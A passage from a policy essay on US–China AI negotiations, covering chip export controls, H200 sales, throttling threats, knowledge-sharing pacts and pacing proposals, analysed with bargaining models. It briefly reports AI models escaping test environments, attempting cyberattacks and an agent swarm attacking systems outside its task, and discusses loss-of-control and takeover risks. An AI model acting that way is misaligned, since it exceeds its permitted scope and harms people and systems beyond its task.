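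Selling chips is a less lasting concession than giving up a province, because chips become outdated. If a shipment loses a third of its value each year relative to new chips, it will have lost about 70% after three years. The buyer needs regular replacements, which gives the seller a chance to reconsider. But the models the buyer trained and the skills its engineers acquired will outlast the chips, so stopping sales can't fully reverse the concession.

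Chips are also small enough to smuggle, and a company can use them without owning them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how Chinese developers rented American compute in overseas data centers until a new rule closed the loophole in November 2026. That month the Commerce Department also imposed export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. China will concede less for legal access to chips if it can get them in other ways.

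Unlike a mountain pass, chips are something a country can learn to make. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to develop its own AI. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, is less worried. In remarks published by the law firm Covington (2026), he says Chinese chipmakers are a couple of generations behind and that controls on manufacturing tools are holding them back.

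Rhodium Group estimates that under strict export controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows quickly. China has less reason to make concessions for chips that it expects to produce itself in a few years.

Fearon's distinction between smooth and sudden changes in power also applies to chips. If more compute always brings slightly better AI, the United States could sell chips in small amounts without risking much at each step. But many people expect AI systems to become able to build their own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes an unresolved dispute over whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects. If the advantage would be decisive, a modest shipment at the right time could matter as much as the ridge.

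### What each side could check

| Part of a deal | What the other side could observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chip sales | Export licenses, customs records and company accounts | Resale after delivery |
| Total computing capacity | Large data centers and their power supplies | Smuggled chips at small sites, and rented capacity abroad |
| Rented compute | The provider's records of customers and usage | Customers who hide behind other companies |
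| Limits on training | Models that developers release | Models that they keep private |
| Safety testing | Documents and inspections, if both governments allow them | Whether developers act on the results |

It would be easier to check how many chips a country has than what it does with them, so a first AI agreement could begin with chip shipments and large data centers, just as the 1963 test ban covered only tests that each side could detect from abroad.

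These are not the things the United States would most want from a safety deal. A developer could respect a limit on chips and still train a dangerous model, especially if better methods let it do more with the same compute. Limits on training would address the danger more directly, but would probably require inspectors or hardware that reports how it is used, which both governments might regard as spying.

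### The threat of throttling

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI, after unreleased models had escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A month later, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) considered how to get China to slow down as well. They assume that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to win a deal that binds both countries.

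Restricting chips is the obvious way for the United States to slow Chinese AI. Suppose the benefits of AI total 1 and China expects to catch up and get half of them, but each country will lose 0.1 to waste and accidents in the race. Racing is then worth 0.4 to China, so it will refuse a pacing deal that gives it 0.35. If tighter restrictions would reduce its share to 0.3, racing is worth only 0.2 and China will prefer the deal.

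With these numbers the threat is credible, because if China refuses, the United States gets 0.6 from a race with restrictions and only 0.4 from one without them. The United States also has a reason to keep the deal, which gives it 0.65. But this reason holds only if China can start racing again. If the pause left China unable to do so, the United States could tighten the restrictions later at little risk. China would want protection against this before it slowed down.

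*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who regard American calls for an AI slowdown as an attempt to contain China and protect the American lead. Such statements may also be a bargaining position. But a state that expects to catch up would have good reason to refuse permanent terms based on today's gap, as a rising state does in the bargaining models. An agreement that expires, or under which the gap gradually shrinks, would be easier for Beijing to accept.

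China can also make threats, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks China's restrictions on exporting them frightened the Trump administration into a technology truce. Throttling would therefore hurt the United States beyond the loss of chip sales. If American leaders seem unwilling to accept that harm, Beijing may ignore the American threat.

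### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose offering the laggard something instead. In their model, two states do AI research and make discoveries at random. One discovery, which neither can predict, will produce "transformative AI", which benefits whoever gets it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both.

Under their pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, they start racing again. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of useful technology without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one is experimenting.

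The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but that may not work, because the leader would keep moving further ahead and eventually no longer need to pay. The laggard will want to start racing before that happens. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to race again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to cooperate. Chadefaux's rising state gives up weapons for the same reason.

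The pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the laggard is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself because it is so likely to win.

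Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. In this example, if losing the race would do less harm, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has less to fear from a race. The size of the gap also matters less if everyday AI is not very valuable. A laggard that is far enough behind will then stop researching even if the leader shares nothing.

The pact can hold despite some secrecy. A laggard might research in private while receiving the leader's technology, but this may not be worth the expense if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do great harm. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule. For some other values of the model's parameters, secrecy makes the pact fail.

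The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb objected, and several of them could have built one within a decade. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some scholars doubt that the United States ever intended a trade, and some studies have found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

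The treaty shows that many states have accepted permanent second place in return for other benefits, which seems to contradict Goldstein and Salib's premise. But some of these states had American or Soviet protection, and few hoped to rival the superpowers. China is much stronger and has no ally that could protect it from the United States.

The two proposals may also interfere with each other. Throttling makes racing less attractive to China, but it also widens the gap, and the leader in Stafford and Trager's model may stop sharing if it grows too wide. The current gap between the United States and China is hard to place in that model, which measures gaps in discoveries rather than months. American knowledge also reaches China without a pact. Just Security describes how employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote software to collect the outputs of American models, which a company can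 use to train its own.

### The H200 sales

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, to resume some sales in return for 15% of the revenue. By December it had also approved sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The government planned to collect a 25% tariff on these chips by routing them through the United States, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

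In October 2025 Washington also suspended a rule that extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and in exchange Beijing paused its new restrictions on rare earths. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a "freeze-for-freeze agreement". So American officials were already bargaining with export controls, but for revenue and calmer trade relations. None of these deals required China to do anything about AI safety.

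Critics thought the United States was giving away too much. The think tank FDD (2025) called the decision to allow H200 chip sales to China a concession in both the short and long term, and warned that American components had already helped China's military AI. But The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) said that China didn't want the chips.

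Beijing was slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. By July 2026 the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). In August the Chinese government let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies. Each had American permission to buy up to about 100,000, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most had to stay outside mainland China. In early November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, according to ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026).

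Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. It then announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

In Fearon's model, no state turns down free land. Beijing's reluctance to import the chips makes sense, though, if they would increase China's power now but reduce it later. Imports would help Chinese companies train better models this year, but they would also take customers from Chinese chipmakers and leave the country more exposed to a future American ban. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, while the government had more reason to think about the industry's future. Letting in a limited number and keeping the rest abroad looks like a compromise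 between the two.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the American technology industry, and others who share this view hope to keep China dependent on American compute. Beijing has good reason to refuse the chips if buying them would keep China dependent, while Washington has good reason not to sell them if they would mainly help China catch up. A sale makes sense to both governments only if they disagree about its effects, care about different time periods, or get something else in return.

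China's reluctance could also be a tactic, since a buyer who appears indifferent may get better terms. But China left hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong while its companies were short of compute, which is a large sacrifice to make for a bluff. So Beijing probably values self-reliance highly, at least when the alternative is an older chip that Washington could stop selling at any time.

### Should the United States trade chips for safety commitments?

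A "chips for safety" deal would let China buy or rent more American compute if it accepted commitments on AI safety. These might include testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents or limiting the largest training runs.

The best reason to offer China compute in exchange for safety commitments is that China needs to gain something from a deal that slows it down. The United States has already loosened chip controls in return for money and a trade truce, so it could ask for safety commitments too. Access to compute would also protect China from falling far behind while it complied, which would make an American promise of restraint easier to believe. And if Sun is right that controls speed up China's own chip development, the United States will get less for its chips the longer it waits.

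But the chips would strengthen China, whose AI the United States is worried about, and nobody could guarantee that they would stay out of military use. Estevez argues that selling American technology to China would provide "a foundation for the Chinese stack", and that American companies have plenty of other customers. Some supporters of a slowdown, including Anthropic, want tighter controls because they think the United States can slow down only if China does too. Selling chips would make a Chinese slowdown less likely unless the safety commitments slowed China more than the chips sped it up.

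Timing is another problem, because China could easily abandon its safety commitments after receiving chips that are hard to take back. Suppose the United States delivers twelve consignments, each worth 1 to China, and China could gain 3 by secretly breaking its commitments. If all twelve arrive at once, China loses nothing by cheating afterwards. If one arrives each month and the United States detects cheating within a month, China would lose eleven consignments by cheating at the start, which is more than the 3 it would gain.

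Monthly deliveries don't fully solve the problem if the deal has a fixed end. By the tenth month, only two deliveries remain, so China would gain more by cheating than by waiting for them. Expecting this, the United States would stop deliveries earlier, which would give China a reason to cheat even earlier, and the deal could collapse. An open-ended deal avoids this problem, and chips are suited to such a deal because they need replacing.

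Renting compute to China would give the United States even more control, because a provider can cut off access immediately and keep records of how customers use it. Rhodium Group estimates that if Chinese demand were channelled through large American cloud companies, the American advantage in compute would shrink to between three and five times by 2030. It stresses that any coherent policy must first stop smuggling and unregulated rentals. But American control would make renting less attractive to China, which was already wary of depending on chips it could own.

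Small, renewable exchanges look more promising than a single large sale. The United States could begin by renting China compute in return for something it can easily check, such as incident reports or access to released models for testing, and offer more if China complies. Even this would require Beijing to believe that its access will last. Within about a year, Washington went from banning the H200 to licensing it and then tightening related rules, so China has reason to keep investing in its own chips whatever agreement it signs.

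## The case for widening the lead before negotiating

Some American analysts would refuse to trade chips for safety commitments and negotiate limits on AI only once the United States is much further ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has set out this case in detail. He led American policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wants an agreement eventually, because a terrorist who used AI to build a biological weapon could threaten both countries.

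### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

In May 2026 McGuire estimated that Chinese AI was eight months behind American AI. He argues that Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears what terrorists might do with AI. He also argues that it believes it can close a gap of this size, so it won't accept limits that would stop it from catching up. He thinks that even if China signed an agreement, the United States couldn't verify compliance and China would probably cheat.

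McGuire proposes changing what China expects by widening the American lead. Chinese companies can buy some American chips, smuggle others, rent them abroad, and make their own with foreign tools. He thinks closing all these routes could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then see American AI as a grave threat and value even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, because it would expect the United States to use its better AI to detect and punish cheating.

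McGuire compares this with two alternatives, both of which he calls gambles. The United States could loosen its controls, let China catch up, and hope that China keeps its word and doesn't use its new AI against American interests. Or it could leave policy as it is and wait for a disaster, an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear talks with the Soviet Union had achieved nothing substantial before that crisis, but nine months after it the two sides had agreed on a hotline and a test ban.

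In the meantime, McGuire would talk to China about safety but keep export controls off the agenda. Goldstein and Salib would threaten to slow Chinese AI and hold back if China agreed to a deal, whereas McGuire would slow it before negotiating one. But once the United States has closed every loophole in its export controls, it can no longer punish cheating by closing them, and McGuire doesn't say how it would punish cheating instead.

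In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published in September 2026, McGuire finds that nearly every US–Russian agreement limiting important weapons came when the two sides were roughly equal. The main exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty didn't limit the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the United States was ahead. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire wants Chinese leaders to reach a similar conclusion about AI.

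This record supports negotiating at parity at least as well as negotiating from far ahead. McGuire rejects parity because the United States would have to give up its lead, and he says no leading state has ever done that in such an agreement. Britain came close in 1922 when it accepted naval equality with the United States, though it was likely to lose its lead anyway. The 1987 treaty may also make Chinese leaders wary of arms control. By McGuire's own account, Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.

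### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, an American AI developer, argues in *2028* (2026) for a US lead over China of 12 to 24 months. The paper describes two versions of 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. American developers release a breakthrough in 2028 that Chinese developers don't match until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world uses American AI, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

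In the other version, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to work faster in its economy and army, and sells cheap AI services across the developing world.

For McGuire, a larger lead is a way to get a safety agreement. Anthropic wants the lead mainly so that democracies set the rules, and treats cooperation as a further benefit. It says that engagement with China works best when the United States has a large advantage, but it cites no past negotiation to support this. It says more about the dangers of a close race, in which developers may release models before testing them properly and governments may hesitate to regulate. As evidence, it notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. That suggests Chinese developers are less careful, but not that the close race is the reason. Anthropic also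 competes with these companies and would profit from the policies it recommends.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies, so a lead of a year or two may matter much less than Anthropic thinks. He also doubts that a large American lead would be safer, citing a theoretical paper in which adding competitors sometimes made a race less dangerous. That is weak evidence against Anthropic because it concerns the number of competitors rather than the distance between them. Ding's stronger point is that harsher chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if a future agreement relied on chips that report how their owners use them, though he allows that the controls might still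 be worth it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful" because a few months' lead in superintelligence might be decisive, and each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty. He wanted democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years and offer China a deal once it was clear the democracies would win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in exchange for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

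Aschenbrenner was less confident than McGuire that chips would hold China back. He thought China could make good enough chips, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal American methods. He also admitted that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", and he meant the offer partly to discourage last-ditch sabotage.

### How far controls could widen the gap

The starting figure has independent support. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

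There is also good evidence that China can't make enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and will make 4 million in 2027. Even then, the computing power Huawei produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could stay at around 1% through 2028 using only Chinese-made memory. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. In Senate testimony, David Feith cited a separate estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

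Chinese companies also use American chips, so they have far more compute than these figures show. That is why McGuire expects tighter controls to hurt them. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from 6 times China's to 12 times.

The estimates of 18 or 24 months are much less certain, because neither McGuire nor Anthropic shows how to convert a ratio of compute into months of model capability. If Chinese developers can stay eight months behind with about a sixth of the compute, they might not fall two years behind with a twelfth. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers have kept up partly by copying American models, and that the United States could also prevent this copying. It adds that a compute advantage should compound, because developers use compute to run experiments and, increasingly, to have AI do research.

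Even a successful policy would take time to widen the lead. A lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month, and it grows that fast only if Chinese AI stops improving altogether. In that case, an eight-month lead in May 2026 would reach 18 months in March 2027. If Chinese AI kept improving at half the American pace, the lead would reach 18 months in January 2028 and 24 months in January 2029. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so negotiations might begin only after it had arrived.

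### Why a wider lead might make a deal possible

In the bargaining models, a wider lead should get the United States better terms, but it's less obvious why it would persuade China to negotiate. The best explanation is that the two countries now have different expectations.

In the throttling example, each country loses 0.1 of the benefits of AI by racing, and China expects to catch up and get half of the benefits. Suppose the United States expects to get 0.75 of them. After subtracting the loss from racing, the United States won't accept less than 0.65 and China won't accept less than 0.4. These add up to more than 1, so no split would satisfy both.

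| | American share if they race | Least the United States accepts | Least China accepts | American shares both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts differ | 0.75 (US forecast) or 0.5 (Chinese forecast) | 0.65 | 0.4 | None |
| China adopts the American forecast | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Controls widen the lead and both see it | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.95 |

A deal becomes possible as soon as China accepts the American forecast, even if the lead never grows. McGuire could reply that only a larger lead would persuade China. The United States has reason to say it is winning whether or not it is, but Chinese leaders would find it hard to ignore chip shortages at their own companies.

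The argument also depends on Chinese leaders believing that they can still overtake the United States, which McGuire mostly asserts. He points to China's smuggling of chips and copying of American models, but a country that had given up on overtaking the United States would still want better AI. Some leading Chinese scientists already have doubts. According to FDD (2026), Lin Junyang of Alibaba said in January that there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, said the gap might be widening. Both may have said this to get more chips, and the Party's leaders may be more optimistic. But if those leaders share these doubts and still refuse limits, a longer American lead might not change their minds.

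A commentary from NIPP, another think tank, gives a different reason for distrust, saying that China strongly favors arms control on AI, partly because it intends to cheat. McGuire, by contrast, says that China views arms control with extreme scepticism. Both could be partly right if China likes only agreements that nobody can verify. A larger lead would then help only if it made cheating easier to detect, which McGuire expects but doesn't demonstrate.

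### Why China would resist now

If China can foresee the gap widening, it has reason to resist before its position gets worse. In the example, racing without tighter controls looks worth 0.4 to China. If the controls succeed, racing will be worth only 0.05, and a deal may bring China little more than that. Suppose that cutting off rare earths had a one-in-three chance of making Washington drop the controls. That chance would be worth about 0.12 to China, but only 0.05 if China could count on 0.25 from a later deal.

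A rising state can reduce this danger by seeming content with what it has, as China did under Deng. A campaign that the United States openly calls "maximum pressure" does the opposite.

China is already organising its response. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network that pools computing power much as a grid pools electricity, and a single official who oversees both science policy and much of the funding for chips. Sabotage or other preventive action would be a more dangerous response.

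Supporters of pressure can answer that China is already trying as hard as it can to make its own chips. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the export controls and is still far behind. By McGuire's figures, Huawei would have less than half of Nvidia's computing output in 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips as in 2025. This is a good reply on chips, but China could also retaliate by restoring the rare-earth restrictions it paused in 2025. Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or open sales.

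Beijing will give up on catching up only if it also expects the pressure to last, and American policy has given it reason to doubt that. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved these sales within six months, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) says it isn't clear how many of the chips arrived.

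The controls have since become stricter. The November rule on rented compute also requires licenses for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of 2026. One would restrict sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would ban exports of an important type of chipmaking machine. Putting controls into law would make them harder to wait out, but also harder to relax in return for a Chinese concession.

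### Whether the United States would still want a deal

A larger lead could also give the United States less reason to negotiate. Anthropic argues that close competition pushes developers to skip safety precautions. If so, a United States that was two years ahead could slow down without China's agreement. Aschenbrenner wanted this, and suggested that the leader could "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safer. In the example, what the United States loses by racing might fall from 0.1 to 0.02, leaving it little to gain from a deal.

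A wider lead would also give the United States less reason to keep an agreement. McGuire expects China to comply because it would fear American reprisal, but a much weaker China could do little to punish the United States for breaking the limits on American AI. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would concede less in exchange for those limits than McGuire hopes.

His best reply is that the United States would still need China's help against shared dangers. Chinese developers two years behind would eventually build models that can do whatever worries Washington about American models today, including helping someone build a biological weapon. If a developer released such a model for anyone to download, the United States could not recall it, however large its lead. With a longer lead, the United States would have time to prepare, but it would still want China to test Chinese models and restrict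 the dangerous ones.

There is also some evidence that a much stronger state can keep its word. The United States stayed in the 1987 missile treaty for almost three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, and withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. But Russia still had a large nuclear arsenal, and the United States gave up little by complying. A state would find it harder to keep to limits on the technology that gave it its lead.

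Some cooperation doesn't depend on who is ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject McGuire's comparison with arms control. They want the two governments to share methods for testing models and preventing misuse, each acting for its own benefit regardless of what the other does. McGuire accepts that talks can help build relationships while the lead grows. Such exchanges could make both countries safer, but they wouldn't lead either to give up AI capabilities it wanted to keep.

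## The case for settling before the lead grows

McGuire would widen the American lead before negotiating limits on AI. Both countries would keep building more powerful AI in the meantime. People who want an agreement sooner think this period could be the most dangerous, so modest terms now may be worth more to the United States than better terms later.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an American race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and ask what would follow.

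If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the United States built it. That danger would disappear if China didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race. China would probably notice the construction and power use of a secret project. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Tighter security would give China more reason to attack, because it could no longer steal American research.

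Winning the race would also be dangerous. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for other states to respond, and at that speed developers would have little time to work out how to control it. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own government, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

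The argument is strongest against people who expect a short lead to be decisive, as Aschenbrenner did. It is weaker against McGuire, because Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

### Would both sides rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did.

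Suppose one country thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is 10*q* if it holds back and 1 + *q* if it races, so it should hold back if *q* is above about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on the low payoff they give to racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint before holding back itself. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. They keep it low by assuming that states want security more than dominance, and that superintelligence is dangerous even to the winner. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A leader who badly wanted to dominate the other country and thought the risk of losing control was tiny would still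 race.

Danger alone does not stop a race either. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Without an agreement, the United States goes ahead.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues' first worry is that the United States could lose the AI race. Building AI safely takes longer, so a careful leader could fall behind a rival that skips precautions.

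A race could also lead to war. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily measure each other's AI, so each side might think it was stronger. They might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop its rival, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons.

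The third danger is that humans lose control of AI. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This suggests that the concern is common among experts, though it isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Racing would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength. They say it requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then to give in. It also requires Washington to care about safety after winning, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They think China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, so American efforts to win could start a race. McGuire thinks Beijing is determined to catch up, but a country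 can try to match its rival's products without aiming for superintelligence.

They recommend something more modest than a treaty limiting AI. They expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make limits hard to enforce. They think shared safety research is more promising, because no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

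### Risk as a cost of delay

In the earlier example of waiting, A gets 0.3 of the prize now and 0.7 later, so it will accept a permanent deal at today's split only if its losses from waiting are at least 0.4. If the American lead in AI is growing, the United States is in A's position.

Suppose that without a settlement the two states race, and AI may destroy the second period's prize. A binding settlement now would remove this risk. With a 10% chance of disaster, waiting lowers A's expected payoff by 0.07, because A has 0.7 to lose, and lowers B's by only 0.03. The smallest permanent share A would accept therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.47. A would accept 0.3 only if the chance of disaster were at least 57%.

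An AI disaster could do far more harm than that. If it also did harm worth 3 to each state, or three times the value of the prize in one period, A would accept today's split at a risk of about 11%. In general, A settles for 0.3 once the chance of disaster multiplied by A's loss reaches 0.4. If A's loss were 40, a risk of 1% would be enough.

| Chance of disaster if they wait | Permanent shares for A that both accept, if only the prize is lost | The same, if each state also loses 3 |
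|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.83 |

Shared risk makes an early deal easier, but it doesn't determine the terms. A might hold out for 0.6 because it knows B is frightened too, so each has a reason to seem less worried than it is. Larger losses should at least shorten the standoff. In Fearon's model of holding out, doubling each side's yearly loss from 5 to 10 cuts the average delay from a year to six months.

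The two states can settle without agreeing about the danger. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 1%, with the larger losses, A will accept as little as 0.13 and B will concede up to 0.52. But A may have to concede a lot to get a deal. The United States could be in this position if its officials are more worried than China's.

The deal must also make AI safer. If it removed only half of the risk, A would accept today's split only if the risk were at least about 20%, rather than 11%. The United States would have little reason to give up better terms later for a treaty that barely changed what either country's developers did.

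A wider lead might come too late to reduce the risk. Its supporters can reply that a leader with time to spare can be more careful, but the lead could not reach even 18 months before March 2027, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that the danger could arrive by then.

### Amodei's plan to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and he thinks this has made progress much faster since the summer. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. In September he wrote that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now thinks an extra year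 or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments.
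- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants to settle without giving up the American lead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that Amodei wrote that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over Chinese companies. Amodei would also refuse to sell chips to China and would stop its companies from copying American models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports keeping the export controls and calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

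Amodei would start negotiating earlier than McGuire but keep much of McGuire's policy. The two aims are hard to combine. With an eight-month lead, American companies could slow down by at most eight months before Chinese developers caught up. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too. His third step is therefore more important than its place at the end of the list suggests, even though he has the least influence over it.

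In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in Amodei's plan, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that China could reliably use it to dominate democracies. Amodei could reply that both are possible and that either would be bad. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think its chance to act is running out, and this objection is harder to answer.

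Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that preserved existing leads would benefit Anthropic, which is a good reason for governments to set the rules but doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

### Advice for the September talks

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written just before the two governments met, did not expect a treaty. It proposed five smaller steps:

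1. Set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. Define the kind of security threat that would justify slowing down.
3. Form a working group on pacing and set a date for it to meet.
4. Declare that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI.
5. Have the two presidents issue a joint statement.

The red phone resembles the safety channel that the governments agreed to set up later that month. Publishing safety research could help even if China didn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use American methods to make their own models safer. The other steps would mostly prepare for a slowdown, and none of them would require a developer to delay a model.

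Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American delegation, had already rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replies that his objection might no longer apply if China were willing to cooperate, and that the United States should at least ask. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party has selfish reasons to agree. A rogue AI could threaten the Party's rule, and Beijing probably fears a careless American company more than a careless Chinese one.

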